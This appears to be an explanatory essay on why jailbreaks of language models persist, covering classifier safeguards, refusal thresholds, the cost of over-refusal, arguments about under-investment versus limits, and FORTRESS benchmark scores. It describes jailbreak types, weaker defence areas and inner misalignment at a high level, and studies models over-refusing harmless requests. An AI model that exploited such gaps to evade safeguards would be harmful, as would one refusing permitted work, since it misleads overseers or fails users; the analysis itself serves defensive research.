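# Whether remaining jailbreaks are a chosen trade-off with helpfulness or an inability to defend

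## Jailbreaks, safeguards and what refusal costs

Large language models are programs that write text in reply to requests. The companies that develop them try to stop them from helping with some requests, such as making a chemical weapon or writing ransomware. Safeguards are the measures they use to do this, from training a model to refuse to closing a user's account. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help the safeguards are meant to block. People still find jailbreaks in models whose developers have worked hard to prevent them. Perhaps developers accept the remaining ones because blocking them would make the product less useful, or perhaps nobody knows how to remove them. Much of the disagreement is about what is lost when a model refuses a request.

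*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), an early study of jailbreaks, gives a mild example: "What tools do I need to cut down a stop sign?" If a model declines to answer and a user rewrites the prompt until the model lists the tools, the rewritten prompt is a jailbreak. It is harmless, since any hardware shop could supply the same list.

A narrow jailbreak is a prompt that unlocks this one answer and little else. A universal jailbreak is one reusable technique that unlocks most harmful requests in a domain. Developers worry far more about universal jailbreaks because a novice trying to build a weapon needs many correct answers in a row and cannot check any of them, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The paper models such a project as a chain of independent, equally hard steps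 and gives the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each. On the cruder assumption that one missing answer ends the project, a ten-step project would succeed about 0.6% of the time. A universal jailbreak raises the chance at every step towards 100%.

Studies differ on how much a jailbreak must unlock to count as universal. In red-teaming (authorised attempts to break a system's safeguards to test them), Sharma and colleagues set ten questions and asked for at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set eight questions in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Developers and hackers also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted what he presented as forbidden answers from Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model released in June 2026. An Anthropic spokesperson then told SecurityWeek that the post did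 not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems.

Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort an attack still needs, and how easily someone could find the technique. The score can change even if the model's behaviour stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of a software flaw called Log4Shell. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner already detects it.

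### The layers a request passes through

In a heavily defended system, an input classifier checks each request first. A safety classifier is a separate automated system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it scores as harmful. Anthropic's are themselves language models, usually smaller than the model they guard. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's post accompanying the paper, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The team used a language model without refusal training to generate sample requests and answers of both kinds. They then translated and reworded the samples, added known styles of jailbreak, and mixed in a pool of ordinary harmless queries. The list of permitted content was essential to keep the classifier from blocking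 too much.

If a request gets past the input classifier, the model may still decline it because of refusal training, in which developers reward the model for turning down harmful requests. This training changes the same network that writes code and corrects grammar, rather than adding a separate filter, so a change meant for one kind of request can affect others.

An output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. In the system that Sharma and colleagues built, it scores the text so far at every token (a word or part of a word), predicting whether the complete answer will be harmful. When the score passes a set level, the system stops the answer. It cannot take back words already on the user's screen, so the classifier has to detect harm early as well as accurately. Cunningham and colleagues later replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that judges the answer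 alongside the request, since an answer can look harmless on its own. To save computation, they added a first screening step that uses less of it. This step can be overly sensitive because it sends suspicious exchanges on for closer inspection instead of refusing them.

A system can fall back to a less capable model instead of refusing a blocked request. The newer Claude Fable 5.2 sends blocked cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Harmless users then still get an answer, though of somewhat lower quality.

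The last layer of defence is monitoring and account bans, which work over days or weeks. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes software that summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries to reveal patterns across an account. Investigators can then warn the user or close the account. Finding a jailbreak usually takes many failed attempts, and a user who keeps setting off the classifiers leaves a record. The only ban figures here are from the second half of 2024 and cover all breaches of Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million banned accounts, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 overturned bans.

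Sharma and colleagues compare a model and the classifiers that guard it to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but an attack succeeds only where the holes line up. A report that someone has beaten a classifier is therefore weak evidence about the whole system.

### How a threshold trades one error for another

A classifier usually outputs a score, say between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the system blocks a request. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), a set of tutorials on machine learning and evaluation, shows how sweeping the threshold across its range traces a curve of all the available trade-offs. Better training can improve the curve, so that the system catches more harmful requests for the same number of wrongful blocks. The developer still has to choose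 a point on the curve, and the curve's overall quality doesn't determine which one.

Some harmful requests are much harder than others to tell apart from harmless ones. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026) reports tests of a detector for models that take images as well as text. Across a range of thresholds, the detector easily separated several kinds of unsafe request from harmless ones, but one kind overlapped heavily with them. The researchers set the threshold at 0.4 to keep false refusals low, and noted that an operator could change it without retraining.

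A poorly chosen threshold can also make a classifier less effective. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safeguards in Southeast Asian languages, found that two openly available classifiers, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, had their best F1 scores at a threshold of around 0.1, well below the commonly used 0.5. F1 combines the share of harmful requests a classifier catches with the share of its blocks that are correct. Some jailbreaks that get past such a classifier at 0.5 might therefore have been stopped at a lower threshold.

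Sharma and colleagues first decided how much over-refusal, the blocking or refusing of harmless requests, they would tolerate. They then tried combinations of input and output thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within their limits. One limit was that false positives (harmless requests that are blocked) could rise by at most 0.5% on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. A developer can also deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless as a safety margin, as Anthropic did on a large scale with Fable 5.

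Fractions of a percent in a classifier's false-positive rate matter. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier catches 95 of those. With a false-positive rate of 0.38%, it also blocks about 38,000 harmless conversations a day, so about one block in 400 is correct. With a rate of 0.05%, it blocks about 5,000 harmless conversations, and about one block in 54 is correct. When harmful conversations are this rare, even a very accurate classifier mostly blocks harmless ones.

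Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That is about 19 conversations, too few to distinguish from chance. Cunningham and colleagues found that their later system flagged 0.05% of live traffic. The two rates measure slightly different things, and the difference between them reflects a redesigned system rather than one classifier at two settings.

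If it were one classifier, though, and the stricter setting caught four more of the 100 harmful conversations, each extra catch would mean flagging another 8,250 harmless ones. Hardly any developer would accept that if the four users wanted something a search engine would give them, but many would if one of them were close to making a nerve agent. The choice depends on how much harm a miss can do, which the classifier's error rates don't measure.

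The average also doesn't show which users are wrongly blocked. Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable rise in false positives on chemistry questions than on general traffic. In the invented service, if all 5,000 wrongful blocks fell within 50,000 conversations about computer security, one in ten of those conversations would fail, and a security engineer would consider the product broken even though most other users would never notice a problem.

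### What stronger safeguards cost

Over-refusal harms operators as well as users. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of a safety classifier for a local linguistic setting, reports that false positives in field use annoyed users and raised maintenance costs. Over-refusal can be reduced. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor with equally robust safeguards, though both the reduction and the robustness are the company's own claims.

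Classifiers also use computing power. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an overhead of 23.7% for the first generation and about 1% for the next. The need to limit delay also constrains their design. A classifier that waited for the complete answer would have more text to judge, but the user would see nothing until then, so Sharma and colleagues required that answers still appear word by word.

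Safeguards can delay a release or limit who can use it. In early 2025 Anthropic's policy allowed it to deploy models with dangerous chemical or biological capabilities only if it could reduce the risks to an acceptable level, so it needed working safeguards before it could sell them. The company now releases some models in two versions with different safeguards. Claude Mythos 5.2 has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but looser safeguards, and organisations generally have to apply for access to it. Anthropic's enterprise customers can also use it without that vetting, but only through Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities.

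Some misuse, such as an extortion campaign, shows only across many requests, so monitoring needs stored data. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this as the reason for keeping prompts and answers from its most capable models. The default is at least 30 days (Anthropic, *Covered Models*). Some business customers had contracts under which Anthropic stored nothing, and they objected that the retention rule made the models hard to use with sensitive information (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). Anthropic now offers eligible customers a temporary exemption while it introduces a system that can keep the data in the customer's own cloud.

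Safeguards also take staff time. In the month before launching Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's safeguards by moving people from other teams, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Better engineering has already cut the computing cost of safeguards to a small fraction of what it was. It is less clear that engineering can reduce customers' objections to data retention as much, because they object to the storage itself.

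### Helpfulness and refusal inside one model

Wei and colleagues gave an early account of why refusal training fails, and they put a conflict between goals at the centre of it. A developer trains a model to predict ordinary text, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. The study's term for the result is competing objectives: a prompt can set the first two kinds of training against the third, and refusal sometimes loses. The cause, they argue, probably lies in what the training optimises. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model on which they say GPT-4 is based, the quantity was in outline

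total = reward for preferred answers − β × (drift from the earlier model) + γ × (skill at predicting ordinary text)

where β and γ are weights that the developer picks. More refusal raises the total only if it does not cost too much on the other two terms. A larger model trained on the same formula inherits the same conflict, so Wei and colleagues did not expect scale to remove it. They named a second failure as well, mismatched generalisation: a model learns abilities from an enormous range of text, and its safety training covers only part of that range.

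"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" tested 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4 and on Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model of the time. When harmful requests were put plainly, GPT-4 complied with 3% of them and Claude with none. Both models complied with every request under at least one of 28 jailbreak methods.

Claude's handling of role-play jailbreaks fits both explanations of why jailbreaks persist. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained the model to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play jailbreak they tried on it failed. But Claude also refused a harmless control request in the same role-play form, so the defence caused some over-refusal, and it did not stop other kinds of jailbreak.

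Simple filters on inputs and outputs existed in 2023, and developers have since added separate classifiers trained to resist jailbreaks. Because a classifier does not have to be helpful, much of the conflict between helpfulness and safety moves from the model's training to the choice of the classifier's threshold. Wei and colleagues also raised the concern that a filter less capable than the model it guards may miss things the model understands. The low-compute screen in Anthropic's newest design may partly address this concern, since it uses the guarded model's internal activity.

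### The model that refuses everything

A system with the strictest possible threshold blocks every request, which makes it impossible to jailbreak but also useless. Sharma and colleagues went some way in that direction with a prototype that refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Red-teamers spent more than 3,000 estimated hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak, but the researchers call its refusal rate impractically high.

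A model that refuses every request can't be jailbroken, so a perfect defence exists. When Anthropic writes that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, the claim can only concern models that still answer questions. Anyone who says that developers are unable to defend their models therefore has to say how useful the models must remain. For instance, the claim might be that developers can't do it while blocking no more than 0.5% of harmless conversations and keeping computing costs at a level the product can bear. The same developer might succeed if 5% could be blocked.

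## Two explanations for jailbreaks that remain

People who explain why jailbreaks survive mostly argue from what companies want. Some think companies have little reason to stop jailbreaks and so don't bother, while others think companies have every reason to stop them but can't.

### The case for choice

"Companies do not care about jailbreaking," wrote Tim Van hamme, in *Jailbreaking*, a post from security researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium, adding that he could not entirely disagree with them. The post is undated, and its newest references are from 2024. With the missing steps filled in, his argument runs:

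1. A successful jailbreak gives an attacker little that search engines, textbooks or online communities don't already offer.
2. An attacker who wants more can download a capable open model with its safeguards already removed, which is less work than fighting a company's defences.
3. So stopping jailbreaks on a commercial model prevents little harm.
4. Companies pay for safeguards roughly in proportion to the harm those safeguards prevent.
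5. So companies have little reason to pay for stopping jailbreaks, and jailbreaks persist.

The fourth step is the weakest. Van hamme doesn't state it and gives no figures for what any company spends. Companies also pay to avoid bad press, lawsuits and regulation, and he himself notes that jailbreaks get a lot of media attention.

He expected the first step to fail as models became more capable, and there is now some evidence that it has. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests safeguards. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a 2026 podcast interview, he pointed out that Google had disrupted an attacker who used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw. He also cited Cambridge research on Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, which had reportedly used language models to troubleshoot explosives and trained its cells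 in jailbreaking. The episode's notes link only to press coverage of that study. If the report is right, it also counts a little against the second step, because the group learned jailbreaking even though open models were available. Still, FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open model, so the easier route exists. That route makes a company's own safeguards pointless only where the open model is as good at the dangerous task.

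A different argument for leaving jailbreaks alone came up in *evhub's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, asked what his company should be doing differently. Ted Sanders, who works at OpenAI, proposed switching off a feature of Anthropic's programming interface. Customers use the feature to steer answers more closely, and Sanders thought it also made jailbreaks easier. Another commenter disagreed, for reasons that go well beyond the one feature:

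1. Jailbreaks of current models do modest harm compared with what far more capable systems might do.
2. What a company spends on stopping them comes partly at the expense of reducing those larger risks.
3. Work on robustness today helps with the larger risks only where it is good practice for them.
4. So companies should not generally put jailbreak robustness ahead of other concerns.

The commenter allowed that a company would probably need robust safeguards once its models could help people make biological weapons.

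This is advice to companies, so it explains the remaining jailbreaks only if companies follow it. The replies from inside the companies don't suggest that they did. Sanders said OpenAI had switched the feature off for safety even though it knew customers loved it. A reply on Anthropic's behalf gave one reason for keeping it, which was that the company thought its Constitutional Classifiers could withstand that kind of jailbreak. Neither company treated robustness as unimportant. Customers do lose something without the feature. O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model* lists it among the tools that model providers withhold and that would help developers build more reliable products.

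### The case for difficulty

Scott Alexander drew the opposite lesson from the release of ChatGPT. In December 2022 he wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that the world's leading AI companies did not know how to control their AIs. His argument was roughly this:

1. OpenAI badly wanted a chatbot that journalists could not trick into saying something offensive.
2. Very able people worked on the problem with the best methods they knew.
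3. Users found thousands of prompts that defeated their work.
4. A company that wants something badly, tries hard and fails is unable to do it.

The last step generalizes too far. OpenAI's main method was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers as rewards and punishments. Its failure in 2022 is evidence about that method, but weaker evidence about the classifiers that developers have since put around their models.

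By Alexander's own figures, companies could make jailbreaks much rarer, but it would take a lot of training examples. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had earlier trained a story-writing model to avoid violence, and needed 6,000 examples of failures to halve the rate of new ones. Alexander guessed that another 6,000 might halve it again, and so on without ever reaching zero. On that guess, ten rounds (60,000 examples) would cut the rate about a thousandfold, and a jailbreak that once took five minutes to find would take about 85 hours. He expected companies to end up with ordinary computer security, which "Mossad and a few obsessives" can break. He thought this might be good enough for the next few products, but not for a system where even one failure would be disastrous.

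In the essay, Alexander also suspected that OpenAI had released ChatGPT so that the public would find its failures for free, and he saw no incentive for the company to change that strategy until it started to fail. If he was right, OpenAI released a chatbot that it expected to have flaws, and his example partly supports the view that jailbreaks remain by choice.

*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a forum post, makes a similar inference and adds a diagnosis:

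1. Companies train models to refuse plainly harmful requests, and nobody rewards a model for giving out a nerve-agent recipe.
2. The models can tell that such requests are harmful, apparently even while jailbroken.
3. Companies have huge economic, regulatory and reputational incentives to stop jailbreaks.
4. People still jailbreak newly released models within a couple of days.
5. So the models have not taken in the rule against helping people do serious harm. They have learned narrower habits that agree with the rule on familiar requests and depart from it on unfamiliar ones.

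In this last condition, called inner misalignment, a model trained towards one goal ends up pursuing something else that looked the same during training.

The third premise contradicts Van hamme. Each side is probably generalising from some companies to all of them. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that when FAR.AI reported a serious universal jailbreak to one developer, the developer answered "that's not on our roadmap", while another treated the same kind of finding as a top priority. The post also says only that companies want to solve jailbreaks "at least in appearance", and a company that just wants to look safe can stop once the well-known jailbreaks no longer work.

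The fourth premise depends on what counts as a jailbreak. If any unwanted answer counts, a couple of days may still be about right. Gleave estimates that a determined expert would need weeks to break the strongest safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Commenters mostly disputed the diagnosis. One argued that many jailbreaks deceive the model about the circumstances, so it applies a decent rule to false facts, much as an honest person can fall for a con. The same commenter added that a language model can write as many different characters, and that bad behaviour by one of them doesn't show that the usual assistant has bad values. The post's author replied that what matters is whether the model as a whole is safe.

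This dispute bears on whether better models will resist jailbreaks without extra effort. If jailbreaks work because models are gullible, smarter models might be harder to fool. So far that doesn't seem to have happened. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker credited recent gains in robustness to effort and investment, and had not yet seen evidence that smarter models were the main cause. The speaker's team had still jailbroken every model it tried.

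### Under-investment, trade-off and limit

If effort and investment produce robustness, some of the remaining jailbreaks may survive because of under-investment, meaning that a company hasn't applied available methods that would stop them with little extra over-refusal. Van hamme's argument, if it works, explains these jailbreaks.

Companies may be under-investing in filtering training data so that a model never learns the most dangerous material. According to Gleave, independent researchers and the UK's AI Security Institute have validated the method, and OpenAI used it for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. He says it has not become standard because nobody wants to change the most expensive stage of training. FAR.AI could test such changes on a near-replica of a small Nvidia model for about $100,000 a run, or on a much larger one for about $2 million, which a leading developer could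 easily afford. Whether companies that skip filtering are under-investing depends on how much legitimate knowledge it also removes.

A jailbreak can also remain because of a trade-off. The company knows how to stop it, but doing so would take more over-refusal, computing power or delay than the company accepts. *The Jailbreak Arms Race (And Why Defense Keeps Losing)*, a post on a personal blog, points out that these drawbacks compound when a developer combines several defences. If five filters each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests and their mistakes are independent, together they wrongly block about 4.9%. If all five wrongly block the same requests, the total stays at 1%, but the extra filters probably aren't catching many new jailbreaks either.

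People who say that companies choose to leave jailbreaks in place often don't specify whether they mean that companies under-invest in defences or that they accept some jailbreaks as a trade-off with helpfulness. If a company has under-invested, it would need to do more work, and harmless users would hardly notice the result, but if it has made a trade-off, it would need to reconsider what those users should put up with.

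The difficulty argument needs a stronger claim, that some jailbreaks defeat every known defense that keeps the model useful. According to a post on ICLR Blogposts, a site linked to a machine-learning conference, deployed systems are becoming more robust in practice, but "worst-case robustness remains unsolved". *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity* (2025) traces successful jailbreaks to a basic flaw in how models represent text in context, beyond any gap in their safety training. If that is correct, more refusal training alone may not be enough. Classifiers that are language models might have the same flaw, although an attacker would then have to exploit it in two systems at once.

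The existence of jailbreaks doesn't prove that defence is impossible. A commenter on the forum post about inner misalignment claimed that a paper by Yotam Wolf and colleagues had proved that if a model has any chance of behaving in some way, some prompt will make that behaviour almost certain. The commenter withdrew the claim after rereading the paper. Another commenter had already objected that even a sound proof of this kind would not show that defence is hopeless. A password is an input that defeats a cryptographic system, but the system is secure because the password is too hard to find. The relevant measure is therefore the attack cost, meaning the expert hours or money needed to find a working jailbreak.

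Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. So the limit explanation must be about jailbreaks that a company has not yet seen. Under this explanation, attackers will keep finding new ones easily enough to matter, however many the company fixes.

Gleave worked on robustness for most of a decade believing the problem was unsolvable, but he no longer believes this for most kinds of misuse. He now thinks defenders with the right technology have the advantage when someone wants detailed, extended help with a harmful request, because the attacker has to make the model understand the harmful aim and keep cooperating for thousands of words without any monitor noticing. He remains pessimistic about dual-use requests, which serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Redwood Research's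 *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* describes other ways a company could try to prevent catastrophic misuse if its models can't be made to refuse reliably.

### The attainable frontier

One curve, the attainable frontier, can represent all three explanations. It shows the highest attack cost that any developer could achieve with present methods at each rate of over-refusal. The curve never slopes downwards, because a developer who is allowed to block more harmless requests can always choose not to.

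As an invented example, suppose a universal jailbreak takes an attacker 50 expert hours when the best current defences may block 0.1% of harmless requests, 400 hours when they may block 1%, and 1,500 hours when they may block 5%. Suppose also that users abandon the product above 5%. The refuse-everything model is at the far end of this curve, where it blocks every harmless request and nobody would use it.

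A developer that blocks 1% of harmless requests and whose safeguards take 20 hours to break is below the frontier. Its safeguards could last 400 hours at the same over-refusal rate, so its remaining jailbreaks are due to under-investment. A developer that blocks 0.1% and whose safeguards last 50 hours is on the frontier. It would have to block ten times as many harmless requests to reach 400 hours, and if it prefers not to, its remaining jailbreaks reflect a trade-off.

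Suppose a defense must withstand 10,000 hours of attack to keep a determined group from obtaining a weapon. No point on the usable part of the curve comes close, so both developers face a limit. If 300 hours were enough, neither developer would face one. A claim about a limit therefore needs a figure for how much robustness is necessary, and that figure depends on the harm. Alexander's "ordinary computer security" might be more than enough for offensive jokes but far too weak for nerve agents.

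The curve also applies only to a fixed allowance for computing power and delay. Anthropic found that its combined classifier for requests and answers cut successful jailbreak attempts by more than half in human red-teaming, but needed 50% more computing power. A company that declined to use it for that reason would have been trading protection for computing power, even if its over-refusal rate never changed. Anthropic's engineers then found a design that needed less computing power, which moved the frontier.

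The commenter who opposed Sanders's proposal used almost the same picture, saying that switching off the interface feature was not on the "cost-robustness pareto frontier". A measure is off that frontier if another would give the same protection at a lower cost, or more protection at the same cost. A company that turns down a measure that would stop some jailbreaks therefore need not be under-investing, as long as it uses the better one.

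Gleave estimates that safeguards need about a year of iteration before they are ready for a product. So a company that begins today will stay below the frontier for months, even if it has plenty of money and sincerely wants to catch up. Its jailbreaks during that year result from earlier under-investment.

### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations predict different results if a developer spends more on known defense methods or accepts more refusals. They also predict different patterns across developers.

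| Explanation | Spending more on known methods | Accepting more refusals | Comparing developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-investment | Attack cost rises a lot and over-refusal hardly changes | Attack cost may rise, but the developer blocks harmless users whom better engineering would have spared | Some developers are much harder to jailbreak than others with the same over-refusal rate |
| Trade-off | Little changes, because the developer already uses the best methods | Attack cost rises substantially | The developers that are hardest to jailbreak also refuse more harmless requests |
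| Limit | Attack cost may rise but stays below what the harm requires | The same, until the model is no longer useful | Even the most robust developer falls short |

The restriction to "known methods" matters because research spending can produce a new method that moves the frontier, which improves robustness under any of the three explanations. So if a company spends heavily and gets better results, that alone doesn't show that it had been under-investing.

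Comparing developers has a similar problem. Company A's model may be harder to jailbreak than company B's because A's engineers did better work, or because it blocks three times as many harmless requests. We can't distinguish these explanations by measuring only how hard each model is to jailbreak. A wide gap between A and B is also compatible with a limit on how well developers can defend their models, because A may be far ahead and still not robust enough for the worst harms.

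### Several explanations in one model

A model's jailbreaks can have different causes. A company may know how to stop a model from listing the tools for cutting down a stop sign but never get around to doing it. The same company might try as hard as it can to block help with nerve agents and still fail to stop an expert who spends weeks on a jailbreak.

A model can also be closer to the frontier on one subject than on another. Gleave reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 are notably more robust on biology than on chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons or explosives. Part of the gap looks like under-investment, since both companies evidently know how to harden a model. Gleave thinks so too, because developers all started with biology. But harmful material is also easier to separate from harmless material in biology than in chemistry. International treaties already list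 the chemical weapons agents, so the sensitive information is how to manufacture them, which overlaps heavily with ordinary industry. Some of the gap may therefore be a trade-off, and bringing chemistry up to the standard of biology could cause more wrongful refusals than hardening biology did.

Anthropic's choices for Claude Fable 5 also differ by subject. When Gleave asked it how sake is fermented, the system treated this as a biology question and passed him to a less capable model. Anthropic can accept such a wide safety margin in biology because it affects comparatively few customers. Gleave doubts that the same approach can work for computer security, where malicious code often resembles ordinary system software and coding assistants bring in much of the revenue. A trade-off might therefore explain the jailbreaks that remain in security better than those in biology, which survive despite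 the wide margin.

The explanation for a jailbreak can also change while the jailbreak stays the same. If a researcher publishes a cheap defence against a jailbreak that nobody could previously stop, any company that could adopt the defence but doesn't is now vulnerable because of under-investment rather than inability.

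## Do models that refuse more resist jailbreaks better?

If jailbreaks remain because of a trade-off, the models that resist them best should also refuse more harmless requests. Testing this requires measuring jailbreak resistance and over-refusal on the same models, but early benchmarks mostly measured only one. *OR-Bench* (2024), the first large benchmark for over-refusal, collected 80,000 prompts that a model should answer and only 600 harmful ones as a check. FORTRESS, a benchmark from the data and evaluation company Scale AI, pairs every harmful prompt with a harmless one.

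### How FORTRESS scores a model

Scale's red-teamers spent just under four weeks in spring 2025 trying jailbreaks on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others. Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) published 500 of the resulting adversarial prompts in *FORTRESS*, and Scale keeps a further set private. The prompts cover chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons; political violence and terrorism; and criminal and financial activity. Each adversarial prompt is a single message, paired with a harmless prompt on the same topic. For example, one adversarial prompt asks how robbers could repeat a famous 1950 robbery against modern security, and its partner asks only for an account of the robbery.

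The red-teamers also wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions for each adversarial prompt, such as whether the answer names specific ingredients for an explosive. Three models (o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) judge each answer against the questions for its prompt, and the majority decides. An answer that contains two of five listed pieces of harmful help scores 40. A model's Average Risk Score, from 0 to 100, is its mean score over all adversarial prompts. Its Over-Refusal Score is the percentage of harmless prompts it refuses, and an ideal model would score zero on both measures.

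The three-judge panel agreed well with human graders, with an F1 score of about 93%. A fourth model, GPT-4o-mini, decides whether a reply to a harmless prompt is a refusal, and it was right about 95.5% of the time. Its 4.5% error rate is large compared with the over-refusal scores, most of which are below 6%. But it can't often mistake a plain answer for a refusal, because it found refusals in only about 0.5% of DeepSeek R1's replies. Even so, differences of a few tenths of a point in over-refusal scores mean little.

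### What the scores of 26 models show

The newest table with both scores is on Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard, last updated on 19 September 2025. These are eight of its 26 models, with lower scores being better:

| Model | Average Risk Score | Over-Refusal Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07 |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) | 18.06 | 5.24 |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 24.76 | 1.89 |
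| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.41 | 13.16 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.01 | 4.45 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 50.61 | 4.45 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49 |

All of these models are now old. Scale has added newer ones, and by October 2026 the lowest risk score on Scale Labs, its evaluation site, was 5.78. The site gives no over-refusal score beside it, so the model with that score may have reduced both risk and over-refusal, or may simply refuse more.

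Across all 26 models, the rank correlation between the two scores is about −0.78. (A correlation of −1 would mean the two scores rank the models in exactly opposite order.) So models that refuse more harmless prompts tend to give less harmful help, as the trade-off explanation predicts. Among the eleven models with the lowest risk scores, the correlation is only about −0.33. Some of that drop is expected because a narrower range weakens any correlation, and with eleven models, −0.33 could easily be chance.

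Among the best models, extra refusal also reduces risk less and less. o3's over-refusal rate is 5.5 points higher than Claude 4 Opus's, and its risk score is 8.8 points lower. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's over-refusal rate is another 13.7 points higher than o3's, but its risk score is only about three points lower, which is within the margin of error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused a fifth of the harmless prompts and still gave some of the harmful help requested.

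But a model's over-refusal score alone is a poor predictor of its risk score. Six models refused between 4.95% and 5.65% of harmless prompts, yet their risk scores ranged from 18 to 40. On the raw figures, 18 of the 26 models did worse on both scores than at least one other model, so their trade-off between the two was worse than what is attainable.

Some of them were outperformed only by a later model, whose developer may have used methods that didn't exist earlier. That can't explain Claude 3.5 Haiku's results, because Meta had already released Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 20.61 for risk and 6.03 for over-refusal, well below Haiku on both. But Haiku is a small, cheap model and may be worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If so, Anthropic was giving up some protection to save computing power.

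Anthropic's Sonnet models show both kinds of change. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, over-refusal fell by 16.6 points and risk rose by 25, as would happen if a developer relaxed its safeguards along a fixed trade-off curve. Claude Sonnet 4 then brought risk down from 38.01 to 24.37, while over-refusal rose only from 4.45 to 5.04. Anthropic could therefore regain most of the robustness it lost with 3.7 Sonnet without giving up much helpfulness, at least once it had the methods it used for Sonnet 4. Letting Sonnet 4 reason before answering (the "thinking" version) cut risk by a further six points with hardly any change in over-refusal, but reasoning takes more computing power and time.

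### What fixed prompts leave out

FORTRESS tests models on prewritten jailbreaks, whereas a real attacker revises a failed prompt and tries again, often over a long conversation. Knight and colleagues name the fixed, single-message format as a limitation. This format could especially favour newer models, because old jailbreaks may stop working on a model that someone could still break with a day's effort. An average risk score also doesn't distinguish a model with one universal jailbreak from one with many narrow ones. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates attack cost directly, but for only four models.

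Even with fixed prompts, measured jailbreak success depends on the number of attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that repeated sampling could draw unsafe answers from a model that had refused at first. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two jailbreak methods. How answers were judged mattered even more. One family of attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time when the researchers searched the replies for keywords, but 2.7% of the time when a model judged whether the replies were actually harmful. FORTRESS judges replies using questions specific to each prompt, which should avoid the worst of this judging problem.

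An attacker can also choose among models. Knight and colleagues took the most harmful answer that any of the 26 models gave to each prompt and got a combined risk score of 89.0, more than six times the most robust model's score.

The choice of topics probably makes the trade-off look milder than it is. Knight and colleagues left out offensive hacking, partly because dual-use requests in that area are hard to classify. Many of FORTRESS's harmless prompts are also easy to tell apart from the harmful prompts they are paired with.

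The 26 models also differ in size, training data and ability. A weak model may score low on risk because it doesn't know the answer. The correlation of −0.78 therefore doesn't show what would happen if a developer made one model more willing to refuse.

### Why other comparisons disagree

Researchers who measured both over-refusal and harmful compliance in 2026 found correlations between them ranging from almost none to very strong. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 openly downloadable models and found a correlation of −0.032. On the OR-Bench prompts, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless requests and complied with 0.30% of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B did better on both, at 0.80% and 0.16%. Airavata, a model from India, refused 40.70% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.70% of harmful ones, and one such outlier can pull a correlation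 towards zero.

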